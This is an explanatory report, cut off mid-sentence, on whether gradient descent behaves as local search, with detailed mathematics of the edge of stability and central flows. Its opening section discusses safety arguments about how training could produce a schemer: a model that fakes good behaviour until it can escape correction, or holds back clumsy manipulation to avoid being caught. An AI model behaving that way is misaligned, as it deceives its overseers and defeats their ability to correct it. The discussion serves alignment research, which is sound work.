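# Is gradient descent local search? Large learning rates, momentum and the edge of stability

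## The claim that gradient descent is local search, and the terms needed to test it

Gradient descent is the standard method for training neural networks. What a network does depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers. A large language model has billions of them. Training starts with random weights and changes them step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training data. At each step, the computer finds the direction in which a small change to the weights would lower the loss fastest, and moves the weights that way. In practice, it estimates this direction from a small random sample of the data, and the method is then called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

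Writers on AI safety often class gradient descent as local search. *Supplement to Why AI alignment could be hard*, an explainer on the blog Cold Takes, describes a local search algorithm as one that picks a candidate model at random, tries small tweaks until one performs better, and then repeats the process. *The “Backchaining to Local Search” Technique in AI Alignment* uses the two terms as near-synonyms in the phrase "local search (think gradient descent)". The label implies a limit on what training can produce. If every step is tiny and must improve the model, training cannot reach a distant set of weights, however good, unless a chain of improvements leads there. One can measure whether training runs actually behave this way.

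### The argument that training cannot hop to a schemer

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) used this conclusion to argue against one account of how training could go badly wrong. He was writing about schemers, models that perform well in training in order to gain power later. He estimated a probability of about 25% that ordinary training methods would produce a schemer when applied to goal-directed models sophisticated enough to scheme.

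There are two rather different stories about how that might happen. A model could pick up a long-range goal for some unrelated reason, work out later that good behaviour in training serves the goal, and start scheming. Or training itself could install the long-range goal, because a model with such a goal would try harder to score well. The locality of gradient descent is mainly a problem for the story in which training installs the goal. (Carlsmith writes of raising reward where the optimization literature writes of lowering loss. For this argument the two come to the same thing.)

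His main example comes from Hubinger (2022), *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the transcript of a talk. In it, a model has learned the goal of getting gold coins within the current episode, roughly the period over which training scores it. Gold coins only roughly match what training rewards, so the model scores lower than it could. The model also understands how its training works. If gradient descent then removes the time limit from the goal, the model's best plan is to do exactly what training rewards until training can no longer correct it, and then go after the coins. Its score therefore rises as soon as the goal changes. Hubinger called this change "a really short and simple modification", since the planning ability is already in place and only the goal has to change.

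A change can be short to describe even if no gradient points to it. In *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, a section of the same report that he also posted separately, Carlsmith objected that SGD cannot "hop" to the nearest high-scoring goal, but has to move there using calculations about tiny changes to the weights. If the coin-seeking model's horizon lengthens slightly, it isn't clear that any scheming results, particularly if the model still could not escape modification within the longer horizon. Without scheming there is no extra reward, and so no slope leading towards the unlimited goal. Taken at face value, the story needs a continuous path from the short-range goal to the long-range one, made of tiny changes that each improve the score.

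Carlsmith imagines a man who mostly wants to spend the near future with his family, and asks whether some tiny adjustment of his synapses would make him care above all about the distant future. Probably none would, partly because a person's goals can't be swapped while the rest of the mind stays the same. If a model's goals are similarly mixed up with its habits and skills, turning it into a schemer takes many coordinated changes, and the requirement that each change improve training performance on its own becomes harder to meet.

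He does not think the objection is decisive, because intuitions about what small improving steps can reach in a very high-dimensional space are unreliable. He gives the example of the mistaken intuition that evolution could not produce eyes. With enough dimensions, SGD may be able to "find a way". Training may also favour some kinds of model so strongly that it ends up with them whatever route it takes. He concludes that incrementalism is a relatively strong objection to stories in which training creates the schemer's goal, but that those stories still deserve examination on other grounds.

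A change that seems to require a jump might also happen gradually. Hubinger was asked about a related change, in which a model stops relying on rough proxies for the training goal and uses its own knowledge of that goal instead. He thought a new circuit would form beside the old ones, give better results, and gradually take over. A long-range goal might develop in the same way, starting as one weak drive among many that happens to motivate a little scheming, then gaining influence because the scheming is rewarded. Carlsmith considers this case and finds it much easier to reconcile with small steps, though he would class it with the stories in which the goal arises by itself.

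*Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* also uses locality as a premise, but reaches the opposite conclusion, that training favours deception. It assumes that each training step makes the model "maximally infinitesimally better" at the training objective. If a model's rough goal already agrees with the intended one in 99% of cases, the post argues, correcting the remainder improves performance very little per step. Learning more about how training works keeps improving performance, and a model that learns enough about its training becomes deceptive. The post acknowledges that a model with a poor understanding of its training may do worse by trying to game it than by simply pursuing its rough goal. In that case, gradient descent would push the model away from deception until its understanding improved.

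Some forum users have tried to turn that gap into a safeguard. They argue that if every capability varies continuously with the weights, a model that manipulates its supervisors skilfully must earlier have been able to do so only clumsily. If supervisors reliably catch and penalize clumsy attempts, that stage scores worse than honest behaviour, and gradient descent never gets past it. The reply is that a capability need not show in behaviour. A model could judge correctly that it is not yet good enough to deceive anyone, hold back, and so avoid the penalty. Even if the model is penalized, the safeguard works only if gradient descent cannot cross a stretch of worse scores, which is a claim about optimization.

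### Loss, gradient, step size and curvature

Write θ for the full list of a network's weights and L(θ) for the loss at those weights. If one thinks of the loss as a height above every possible setting of the weights, the result is the loss landscape, and training is a way of moving downhill in it. The gradient, ∇L(θ), is the list of slopes at the current point, one for each weight, and it points in the direction of steepest ascent. Gradient descent moves the other way:

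θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

Here t is the step number and η is the learning rate, also called the step size. "Step size" is slightly misleading, because the distance moved is η times the length of the gradient, so the same learning rate produces longer moves where the slope is steeper.

Full-batch gradient descent computes the slope of the loss on the entire training set. SGD estimates it from a minibatch, a fresh random sample at each step, which takes far less computation but adds noise. This noise can make the loss on the whole training set go up after a step even when the learning rate is very small. Because such rises come from the noise, not from the step length, researchers who want to isolate the effect of step length often begin with the full-batch method, even though hardly anyone trains real systems that way.

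As η shrinks towards zero and the number of steps grows in proportion to 1/η, the jagged path of gradient descent turns into a smooth curve called gradient flow, which obeys dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Time in this equation is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so 100 steps at η = 0.01 and 50 steps at η = 0.02 both amount to one unit. Along the curve, the loss changes at the rate −‖∇L‖², the negative of the squared length of the gradient, so it never increases. Gradient flow has no learning rate, and *Edge Flow* (2026), a paper that proposes a replacement for it, points out that it cannot capture any effect that depends on how η compares with the curvature of the landscape.

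Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes. A landscape with n weights has an n-by-n table of second derivatives, called the Hessian. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along one of them. Curvature is large and positive across a narrow gorge, near zero along a flat floor, and negative across the crest of a ridge. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. Other authors have used that word for various quantities that they connect with how well a network does on new data. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, use it only for the largest Hessian eigenvalue and claim no such connection. This report follows their usage.

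### Four meanings of "local"

With these terms it becomes possible to separate four claims that the phrase "local search" tends to run together.

- Local information: the update uses only derivatives of the loss at the current weights.
- Gradient flow: the path stays close to the one that infinitely small steps would trace.
- Steady descent: the loss never rises from one step to the next.
- Same valley: training ends in the valley where it began and does not cross a barrier, meaning a region of higher loss between two solutions on the path considered.

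Plain gradient descent satisfies the local-information claim by construction, so people who call it local search can always defend the label on that basis. But the claim is weaker than it looks. In the Cold Takes description, local search tries a tweak and keeps it only if the model performs better. Gradient descent has no such test. It computes the slope at the current point, moves by η times that slope, and repeats from wherever it lands, even if the loss there is higher. The slope describes the effect of an infinitely small change, but a practical learning rate produces a finite one, and the derivatives at the starting point don't determine the loss where that step ends.

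Following gradient flow is a much stronger property, and it implies steady descent. Gradient flow also cannot cross a barrier higher than its current loss, because the loss would have to rise. When steps have some length, a run can have some of these properties without the others. A long step may cross a ridge and land at a lower loss in another valley. A run may also bounce between the walls of a single valley without ever leaving it, while the loss goes up and down.

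Carlsmith's chain of tiny changes that each raise reward combines gradient flow with steady descent. People want to conclude from it that some distant solutions are out of reach, which is a version of the same-valley claim. Two separate obstacles could support that conclusion. The first is that there may be no slope towards the schemer's goal at the model's current position, as when a slightly longer horizon doesn't change the score. The second is that there may be a slope further on, with worse models in between. Larger steps might carry training past the second obstacle, over a stretch that tiny steps would never enter. They do much less about the first, because multiplying a gradient by a bigger number doesn't add a component that it lacked, although a run with larger steps may reach a place where the gradient is different.

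The experiments and models described below come out differently on the four claims, and each needs checking against all of them.

### The largest stable step

How long a step can be before steady descent fails depends on curvature, and the simplest case shows why. Take a landscape with one weight x and loss ½ax², a parabola with its lowest point at zero and the same curvature a everywhere. The slope at x is ax, and a step of gradient descent gives

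xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηaxₜ = (1 − ηa)xₜ

Since the minimum lies at zero, x is also the remaining error. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηa, so after t steps it is (1 − ηa)ᵗ times its initial value. The error shrinks if the multiplier lies between −1 and 1 and grows if it lies outside that range. With positive a and η the multiplier is always below 1, so the error grows only if 1 − ηa falls below −1, which happens exactly when a exceeds 2/η. The value 2/η is the stability threshold of gradient descent. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) states the same limit as a maximum learning rate of 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian.

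Cohen and colleagues illustrate the threshold with a curvature of 20 and learning rates of 0.09 and 0.11. The table adds three more learning rates, and every run in it starts at x = 1.

| Learning rate η | Multiplier 1 − 20η | x after one, two and three steps | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.8, 0.64, 0.512 | slides down one side |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | reaches the bottom in one step |
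| 0.09 | −0.8 | −0.8, 0.64, −0.512 | oscillates and converges |
| 0.10 | −1 | −1, 1, −1 | oscillates for ever at the same height |
| 0.11 | −1.2 | −1.2, 1.44, −1.728 | oscillates and diverges |

At η = 0.09 the threshold is 2/0.09, or about 22.2. The curvature of 20 is below it, and the loss falls to about a hundredth of its starting value in ten steps. A modest increase to η = 0.11 lowers the threshold to about 18.2, which is below the curvature, and the loss grows about 38-fold in ten steps.

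In the runs at 0.01 and 0.09, the error shrinks by a fifth at each step and the loss follows exactly the same sequence of values, so the two runs can't be told apart from the loss alone. At 0.01 the weight approaches the minimum from one side, much as it would under gradient flow. At 0.09 it crosses the minimum on every step, which never happens under gradient flow. Steady descent therefore holds in both runs, although only the run at 0.01 resembles gradient flow.

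With more weights the calculation is the same for each main direction. On a quadratic landscape one can take the eigenvectors of the Hessian as the axes, and along each axis the weights then move independently, with that direction's curvature in place of a. Cohen and colleagues add to the direction of curvature 20 another of curvature 1. At η = 0.09 the error shrinks in both directions, with multipliers of −0.8 and 0.91. At η = 0.11 the multipliers are −1.2 and 0.89, so training makes good progress along the gentle direction while it blows up along the steep one, and the run as a whole diverges. One direction with too much curvature is enough, which is why the sharpness, the largest of the curvatures, decides the matter. (Negative curvature is a separate case. On the crest of a ridge the multiplier is above 1 at any learning rate, and the weights move away from the crest, which lowers the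 loss.)

The loss can fall for some time even when the learning rate is above the threshold. In the two-direction example, suppose η = 0.11 and the initial error is 1 in the gentle direction and 0.001 in the steep one. Nearly all the loss comes from the gentle direction at first, and the total falls for 17 steps. It rises on the eighteenth because the oscillation in the steep direction, initially too small to notice, has been growing by a fifth at every step. By step 40 the loss is more than 40 times its starting value.

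A neural network's loss is not quadratic, and its curvature varies from place to place. Around any point, though, we can approximate the loss with the quadratic that has the same value, gradient and Hessian there. If the sharpness at that point exceeds 2/η, gradient descent would diverge on this quadratic. What it would do on the real loss remains an open question, because the approximation is good only near the point and a growing oscillation soon leaves that region.

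Below the threshold classical theory does give an answer, under the name of the descent lemma, which *Rod Flow* (2026), another paper on continuous models of gradient descent, identifies as the basis of classical convergence analysis. Suppose that the sharpness is nowhere greater than S on the straight line from the current weights to the next ones, and write g for the gradient at the current weights. Moving the weights by −sg, for some number s, changes the loss by at most

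−s‖g‖² + ½Ss²‖g‖²

The first term is the decrease in loss from moving down the slope. The second is the most that curvature can add back. It grows with the square of s and cancels the decrease when s reaches 2/S. For any smaller s, the sum is negative. When s is the learning rate η, this guarantees that each full-batch step lowers the loss as long as the sharpness is below 2/η and the gradient is not zero.

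The inequality holds for every s between zero and η, so the loss is lower than at the start along the whole line of the step. A run that meets the condition therefore cannot jump over a barrier higher than its current loss. Steps of ordinary length are then confined in much the same way as gradient flow, even when they overshoot the bottom of a valley, as in the run at 0.09. An argument about such a run can assume both that the loss falls steadily and that the run stays in the same valley. All of this depends on the sharpness staying below 2/η, and Cohen and colleagues found that neural networks trained at practical learning rates usually break this condition.

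## Full-batch gradient descent on image classifiers: training at the edge of stability

Cohen and colleagues first measured sharpness throughout the training of a small image classifier. The network had two hidden layers of 200 units each, and every unit applied tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. It learned to sort 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures, into ten categories. The loss in the main runs was mean squared error, the average squared difference between the network's outputs and their targets, which were 1 for the correct category and 0 for the other nine.

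Every step used the gradient over all 5,000 images, so any rise in the loss must come from the length of the steps, not from minibatch noise. With full batches, the sharpness can also be compared with an exact value, 2/η. Under SGD the sharpness does not always settle at a fixed value, and nobody could predict its level from the learning rate and batch size.

Other researchers had already found parts of the result. Wu, Ma and E reported in 2018 that full-batch gradient descent converged to points where the sharpness was roughly 2/η, although stability only requires it to be lower. In the same year, Xing and colleagues saw the full-batch loss fall unevenly while the weights bounced between the walls of a valley in the loss. Jastrzębski and colleagues (2019) found that under SGD the sharpness rises early in training and peaks at a level that depends on the learning rate and batch size. When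 they removed the part of each update along the most sharply curved direction, the sharpness rose further than usual, so movement in that direction was evidently holding it down. In 2020 they conjectured that SGD keeps raising the sharpness while training is stable. For full batches, their stability condition reduces to a sharpness below 2/η. Cohen and colleagues credit them with conjecturing the edge of stability, but Jastrzębski's group ran no full-batch experiments, and SGD's noise had made the conjecture hard to confirm.

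### What happens when the sharpness reaches the threshold

In one run, Cohen and colleagues chose a learning rate small enough to avoid instability, η = 2/600, which puts the stability threshold at a sharpness of 600. The sharpness dipped briefly at the start and then rose for the rest of training, but the network reached 99% accuracy before the sharpness reached 600. They call this rise progressive sharpening.

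At η = 0.01 the threshold is only 200, and the sharpness reached it partway through training. The researchers paused the run there and recorded the direction of greatest curvature, the top eigenvector of the Hessian. Then they resumed training and tracked the weights' position along that direction. The weights swung from side to side, a little further each time, much as they do on a parabola that is too steep for the learning rate. At first the swings were too small to stop the loss from falling, but about 215 steps after the crossing, the loss spiked.

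The delay is consistent with the quadratic calculation. At a sharpness of 204, the multiplier is −1.04, so the swings grow by only 4% per step, but over 215 steps they would grow by a factor of more than 4,000.

On a true quadratic the oscillation would keep growing, but in the real network it stopped because the oscillation itself brings the sharpness back down. Over the next several hundred steps the loss went up and down but fell overall, while the sharpness stayed at 200 or slightly above instead of settling at a lower value. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

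They also tested the quadratic approximation directly. At several points in training, they replaced the real loss with its quadratic approximation at the current weights and continued gradient descent on that. Before training reached the edge of stability, the loss curves of the quadratic and real runs nearly coincided. At the edge, the quadratic run soon diverged, while the real run kept making progress.

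In another run, they trained at η = 2/200 until the sharpness levelled off at 200, then cut the learning rate to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately started to rise again and levelled off at the new threshold of 300. So the larger learning rate had been keeping the network out of sharper regions.

### Why small enough steps are impractical

A small enough learning rate always keeps training from reaching the edge of stability, but it makes training slower. When Cohen and colleagues trained the same small network with cross-entropy, a loss that penalizes low probability on the correct category, training took 3,700 steps at a learning rate that avoided the edge and 1,000 steps at a larger one.

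Staying below the threshold would slow training much more for VGG, a deep network of a standard design, which they trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set. When they approximated gradient flow numerically, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Keeping it below the threshold throughout would require a learning rate under about 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. At η = 0.16, ordinary gradient descent finished in 329 steps, about 50 times fewer.

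Of the two VGG runs, gradient flow needed 14.91 units of gradient-flow time, while the run with large steps needed about 53 (329 steps at 0.16). The run with large steps therefore made less progress per unit of time, and it needed fewer steps only because each one covered many more units.

These figures also show which learning rates lead to the edge, assuming the network follows gradient flow until it reaches the threshold. If η is below 2 divided by the peak sharpness under gradient flow, training stays stable throughout. If η is between that value and 2 divided by the initial sharpness, training starts stable and reaches the edge later. For this VGG network, the second range runs from about 0.0009 to 0.32. Learning rates below that range are stable but too slow to be useful, so Cohen and colleagues regard training at the edge of stability as the norm for standard networks on CIFAR-10.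 Two other standard networks, a ResNet and a second version of VGG, gave similar results.

Cohen and colleagues compared two ways of setting the learning rate on the small network. The first, a traditional recommendation, sets the rate at each step to 1 divided by the current sharpness, which makes the loss fall every time. The second keeps the rate fixed at 1 divided by the initial sharpness. The fixed rate often raised the loss from one step to the next, but it still trained faster because progressive sharpening kept reducing the adjusted rate. They tried this on only one network.

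### How general the result is

Cohen and colleagues reproduced the pattern on eleven small architectures with both losses, and on a small language model, a toy regression problem and deep linear networks, which have layers but no nonlinear functions between them. The pattern also appears with momentum, at a different threshold. In the talk *How Does Gradient Descent Work?*, Cohen (2026) showed the same sequence in a vision transformer, a more recent kind of image network.

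The amount of sharpening varies a good deal, however. Cohen and colleagues found less of it in wide networks, in shallow ones and on small or easy datasets. A stable learning rate may be reasonable for such problems. Yoo, Song and Yun (2025) report in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* that the trend with width, which Cohen and colleagues saw with cross-entropy, may not hold for squared loss.

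Depth also affects the sharpness at which a run ends. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in which a five-layer network finished with a sharpness very close to 2/η at each learning rate, while a two-layer linear network ended well below it. A run that starts with a sharpness above 2/η can therefore converge without staying near that threshold.

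With cross-entropy loss, the sharpness usually falls near the end of training. With two categories, the curvature of this loss with respect to the network's output is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Once the network classifies most examples correctly, gradient descent can lower the loss further by scaling up the last layer, which pushes the probabilities towards 1 and the curvature towards zero. The other main factor in sharpness, the sensitivity of the outputs to the weights, keeps growing during this time.

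### Why does the sharpness rise?

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they did not know why progressive sharpening occurs. Under gradient flow, the sharpness S changes at the rate −∇L·∇S, so it rises whenever the direction of steepest descent on the loss also increases the sharpness. An explanation must account for why this is so common in neural networks. In his talk, Cohen called progressive sharpening the signature property of deep learning, and he expected the mechanism that stops the rise at the threshold to apply far more generally.

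Progressive sharpening seems to be caused mainly by the network and its data. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* compared ten optimizers on CIFAR-10 over a wide range of learning rates. Once corrected for each optimizer's overall scaling of the gradient, the sharpness curves nearly coincided until the runs approached the edge of stability. The shape of the curves differed between architectures. At a high enough learning rate, however, the sharpness settles below its initial value and progressive sharpening does not occur.

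One plausible cause is that layers multiply each other's effects. Suppose a network has two weights in sequence, u and v, so its output is uv, and the target is 10. The loss is ½(uv − 10)². If both weights start at 1, gradient flow raises them together until each equals √10. The sharpness starts at 9, dips to 5 on the way, and reaches 20 at the minimum. As each weight grows, a given change in the other has a larger effect on the output, which is why the curvature increases. With four weights in sequence, the sharpness also starts at 9 but ends at about 126.

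Yoo and colleagues analysed a model of this kind, a linear network with one neuron per layer, on real data. They measure the difficulty of a dataset by a quantity Q, the squared length of the smallest set of weights with which a plain linear model could fit every label. For two balanced layers and N examples, they proved that the sharpness at a minimum is at least

(σ₁²√Q + d₁²/√Q)/N

σ₁ is the size of the data along its strongest direction, and d₁ is the component of the labels along that direction. In the two-weight example, N and σ₁ are 1, d₁ is 10 and Q is 100, and the formula gives the correct value, 20. Larger datasets have a larger Q, and deeper versions of the model sharpen more, consistent with Cohen and colleagues' measurements. Q also helped predict how much larger networks with nonlinear functions sharpened. Yoo and colleagues still describe the underlying mechanisms as poorly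 understood.

In another toy model, sharpness rises for a different reason. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that, for particular starting weights and learning rates, the sharpness rises at every step until it passes 2/η. The classifier's margins, which measure how decisively it separates the categories, move closer to zero, and this raises the curvature of the loss itself. The reverse happens late in training with cross-entropy. Rosenfeld and Risteski (2024) proposed another cause of sharpening, outlying examples that pull the weights in opposite directions.

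*Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) attributes one form of sharpening to label noise that is uneven across a network's outputs. This mechanism depends on the random fluctuations of SGD, so it can't explain sharpening in full-batch experiments.

Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, claims to explain why training is forced towards 2/η from any starting point. Write d for the change in the weights at one step and r for a weighted average of the curvature along that step. The loss then changes by exactly

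−½‖d‖²(2/η − r)

These changes add up to the total change in loss over a run, and the loss has a lower bound. So if the weights keep moving enough that the sum of the squared steps grows without limit, r must come arbitrarily close to 2/η, or exceed it, at some steps.

The argument depends heavily on this condition. A run that converges smoothly has a finite sum of squared steps, and its curvature can stay well below the threshold, as it did at η = 2/600. For very small steps, the sum is about η times the fall in the loss, and Litman's lower bound on the curvature drops to roughly zero. Yet VGG's sharpness rose more than 350-fold under gradient flow. The argument may help explain why sharpness ends up near 2/η in a run that keeps moving, but it does not explain why sharpness rises along the way.

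Progressive sharpening is therefore only partly understood. Proofs exist for several small models, and the one in *A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening* (2025) covers a whole training run. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), no one has yet found a quantitative explanation for realistic nonlinear networks. Gan (2026), in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, likewise lists the mechanism as unresolved.

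### In what sense these runs were local

The assumption of steady descent fails most clearly. Full-batch gradient descent at ordinary learning rates repeatedly raises the loss, although the loss still falls over longer stretches.

Many of the networks followed the path of gradient flow closely until the sharpness reached 2/η, and left it soon afterwards. The small language model and the deep linear network did not follow it closely even before that point. A large learning rate also rules out some solutions that gradient flow can reach, because gradient descent cannot normally settle where the sharpness exceeds 2/η.

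The updates still use only local information, as plain gradient descent always does, but these experiments did not test whether the runs stayed in one valley. Above the threshold, the descent lemma no longer rules out a jump over a barrier. But weights bouncing between the walls of a single valley would also produce swings that grow and shrink along a steep direction. Distinguishing the two requires measuring the loss between the points that training visits, as well as at those points.

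## Why the oscillations stay bounded, and the average path they leave

In the image classifiers, the oscillations stopped growing when the sharpness fell back. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023) explained in *Self-Stabilization* that the sharpness falls because the oscillation pushes the weights towards places with lower curvature, an effect they call self-stabilization.

### How an oscillation lowers the sharpness

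A quadratic approximation has the same curvature everywhere, so it can't describe a change in curvature. Damian and colleagues therefore expanded the loss to one order more. Let θ be a point on the floor of a valley, u the direction of greatest curvature there, and S(θ) the sharpness. If the weights sit a distance x up one of the walls, at θ + xu, the gradient there is approximately

∇L(θ) + xS(θ)u + ½x²∇S(θ)

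Here ∇L(θ) is the slope of the floor. The term xS(θ)u pulls the weights back towards the floor, and if the learning rate is too large they overshoot and land higher up the other wall. The quadratic approximation contains only these two terms. The extra term, ½x²∇S, points in the direction in which the sharpness increases fastest. Since gradient descent moves against the gradient, each step also shifts the weights by −½ηx²∇S, which lowers the sharpness.

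This term comes from the shape of the valley. A point at distance x from the floor lies about ½Sx² above it, so points at the same distance are higher where the valley is narrow than where it is wide. The downhill direction from the wall therefore points partly along the valley, towards where it is wider. The pull towards the floor reverses each time the weights cross it, but the pull along the valley depends on x², which is positive on both sides, so the small shifts towards lower sharpness add up.

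This creates a feedback loop in which sharpness above 2/η makes the oscillation grow, and a large oscillation reduces the sharpness. In his talk, Cohen described this as a correction to the traditional theory, which assumes low curvature. On his account, gradient descent converges because its oscillations keep the curvature low.

### The loop in numbers

A loss with two weights is enough to reproduce the loop:

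L(x, s) = ½sx² − gs

The weight x is the position across the valley. The weight s is the position along it, and it also equals the curvature across the valley at that position. The constant g is positive, so the floor slopes down towards larger s, which gives the model progressive sharpening. The loss has slope sx in one direction and ½x² − g in the other, so a step of gradient descent makes these changes:

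x → (1 − ηs)x

s → s + η(g − ½x²)

With η = 0.1, the stability threshold is 20. If g = 2 and we start at x = 1 and s = 20, the multiplier 1 − ηs is −1, so x becomes −1, while s rises by 0.1 × (2 − 0.5) = 0.15. At the next step the multiplier is −1.015 and the oscillation starts to grow.

| Step | x | s | Multiplier 1 − ηs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 20.00 | −1.00 |
| 5 | −1.16 | 20.73 | −1.07 |
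| 11 | −2.07 | 21.28 | −1.13 |
| 15 | −3.26 | 20.81 | −1.08 |
| 18 | 3.72 | 19.58 | −0.96 |
| 23 | −1.90 | 18.07 | −0.81 |
| 30 | 0.53 | 18.96 | −0.90 |
| 36 | 0.38 | 20.10 | −1.01 |

The sharpness s rises while |x| is below 2, because ½x² is then less than g. It peaks at step 11, just after |x| passes 2. The swings keep growing for a few more steps because s is still above the threshold of 20, and these larger swings push s below it. The swings then shrink, the downward push on s weakens, and s starts to climb again.

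Over many steps, s changes by η times the sum of g − ½x². It can stay near a fixed level only if x² averages 2g, which is 4 here. Over the 36 steps in the table, the average is 3.94. The oscillation in x can stay bounded only if the multiplier averages about 1 in size, which keeps s near 2/η. The two updates therefore determine both the sharpness level and the typical size of the oscillation. If a run starts at exactly x = 2 and s = 20, x alternates between 2 and −2 forever and s stays at 20.

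This loss is too simple in two ways. If x starts at exactly zero, it never oscillates and the sharpness rises without limit, so something has to push the weights off the floor. The cycles also widen. At step 36 the sharpness is back at the threshold, but x is 0.38 instead of 1, so the next correction comes later and s climbs higher first. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) adds two terms to almost the same loss. A term in x³ damps the cycles, and a small constant slope in x keeps the weights off the floor. With both terms, the sharpness settles at 2/η after some fluctuations.

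### From two weights to a network

In a network, the strength of progressive sharpening is α = −∇L·∇S, the rate at which moving down the loss raises the sharpness. The strength of the correction depends on β = ‖∇S‖², and the two balance when x² = 2α/β. In the two-weight loss, α is g and β is 1, so x² is again 2g. Damian and colleagues also replaced the steps with smooth equations for the size of the oscillation and the excess sharpness. After a change of variables, these are the predator-prey equations from biology, and their cycles repeat exactly.

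They then proved that, under certain conditions, gradient descent stays close to a constrained path, which moves down the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. The conditions include progressive sharpening, a single unstable direction and limits on the higher derivatives of the loss. The proof covers only on the order of 1/(η√α) steps and doesn't show that the run eventually converges.

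They tested their equations on a fully connected network and a convolutional one, both trained on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, and on a two-layer transformer trained on a sentiment classification dataset. The equations closely predicted the loss, the sharpness and the distance from the constrained path. After a few cycles the oscillation settled near its predicted size, so these networks have the damping that the two-weight loss lacks. The researchers stopped each run when the second-largest curvature reached 1.9/η, before a second direction could become unstable.

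The constrained path also explains why large steps speed up training despite the instability. With one unstable direction, the constraint prevents movement along only two directions, u and ∇S, and the weights can move along all the others at the full learning rate.

### Other explanations of the bounded oscillation

An oscillation could also stay bounded because the valley's curvature decreases away from the minimum. Take a single weight with loss √(1 + x²). The curvature is 1 at the minimum and decreases on either side. At η = 3 the threshold is about 0.67, so on a parabola with curvature 1 the weight would double its distance from the minimum at every step. On this loss it ends up alternating between about 1.12 and −1.12, where each step takes it to the same distance on the other side of the minimum.

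In *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation*, Ma, Kunin and colleagues (2022) proved that this happens from almost every starting point on any symmetric one-weight loss whose curvature falls steadily to zero away from the minimum. They call the growth of such a loss subquadratic. To test for it in real networks, they trained three standard image networks with gradient descent until the loss had nearly stopped falling, then measured the loss along the gradient direction. In all three, the loss grew more slowly than a parabola.

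Flat walls limit the oscillation but don't bring the sharpness at the valley floor down to 2/η. In the one-weight example, the sharpness there stays at 1. Ma and colleagues therefore also studied valleys whose curvature varies along their length, and found that the oscillation moves the weights towards flatter stretches.

Bifurcation theory, the mathematics of how a system's behaviour changes qualitatively as a parameter varies, gives a more general condition. Song and Yun (2023), in *Trajectory Alignment*, describe the onset of oscillation as period doubling: a resting point becomes unstable and a stable two-step cycle appears beside it. They proved that the cycle stays stable for certain losses, including the square-root loss above. Gan extended the approach to networks whose minima form a continuous surface. Whether a stable cycle appears depends on the sign of a number called the first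 Lyapunov coefficient. For a loss f with one weight, this number has the same sign as

3(f‴)² − f″f⁗

evaluated at the minimum, where the marks count derivatives. Flattening walls make the fourth derivative negative and the expression positive. A lopsided valley has a third derivative different from zero, which can also make the expression positive.

Gan also found that every two steps of the cycle shift the weights along the surface of minima by about ηx² times −∇S, which is the same push as in self-stabilization, counted over two steps. He proved that a run starting close enough to a minimum with sharpness exactly 2/η converges if the coefficient is positive and the sharpness varies along the surface. This result applies to the end of training, when the floor no longer slopes. It is still not known why the coefficient should be positive in real networks.

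Self-stabilization and subquadratic growth are different explanations of what limits the oscillation. In the two-weight loss above, the oscillation stays bounded for whole cycles even though the walls are perfect parabolas, so the walls don't have to flatten to limit it. Damian and colleagues measured the loss of networks along the steepest direction and found that it was usually subquadratic when a run first became unstable, but later grew faster than a parabola. With a single weight and a loss that grows that fast, gradient descent above the threshold diverges, yet these networks kept training.

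A more general version of the equations includes the shape of the walls. The oscillation still settles at the same size, √(2α/β), whatever the shape. The shape only shifts the sharpness, to slightly below 2/η if the walls flatten and slightly above if they steepen. This would explain why the sharpness tends to hover above 2/η in runs with cross-entropy loss.

The evidence therefore favours self-stabilization as the main mechanism, with the shape of the walls as a correction. However, Ma and colleagues found flattening walls late in training, when Damian and colleagues would expect steepening ones. Ma and colleagues measured different networks, and they measured along the gradient instead of the direction of highest curvature.

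### The central flow

Following every swing is difficult even with one unstable direction. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, asked instead where the weights go on average. They wrote the weights as an average position plus an oscillation x along the steepest direction, and averaged the expanded gradient over several steps. The average of x is zero, so the pull towards the floor cancels. The average of x² isn't zero. Call it σ², and let θ now stand for the average position, with time counted in steps. The result is

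dθ/dt = −η[∇L(θ) + ½σ²∇S(θ)]

This is gradient flow with a penalty on sharpness. To find σ², they used the observation that sharpness stops rising when it reaches 2/η. By the chain rule, the flow changes the sharpness at the rate

dS/dt = η(α − ½σ²β)

where α and β have the same meaning as before. Only one value makes this zero: σ² = 2α/β. With that value the equation is complete, and they call it the central flow. Below the threshold σ² is zero, and the central flow is ordinary gradient flow. If gradient flow would lower the sharpness by itself, the penalty switches off again and the run leaves the edge of stability.

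Putting the value of σ² into the equation gives an equivalent form:

dθ/dt = −η[∇L − (∇L·∇S/‖∇S‖²)∇S]

The second term subtracts the gradient's component along ∇S. At the edge of stability, the central flow is therefore gradient flow with the ∇S direction projected out, and it moves along the boundary of the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η.

The two-weight loss has nowhere to slide, because raising s is the only way to lower the loss on its floor. Give it a third weight v that also adds to the curvature:

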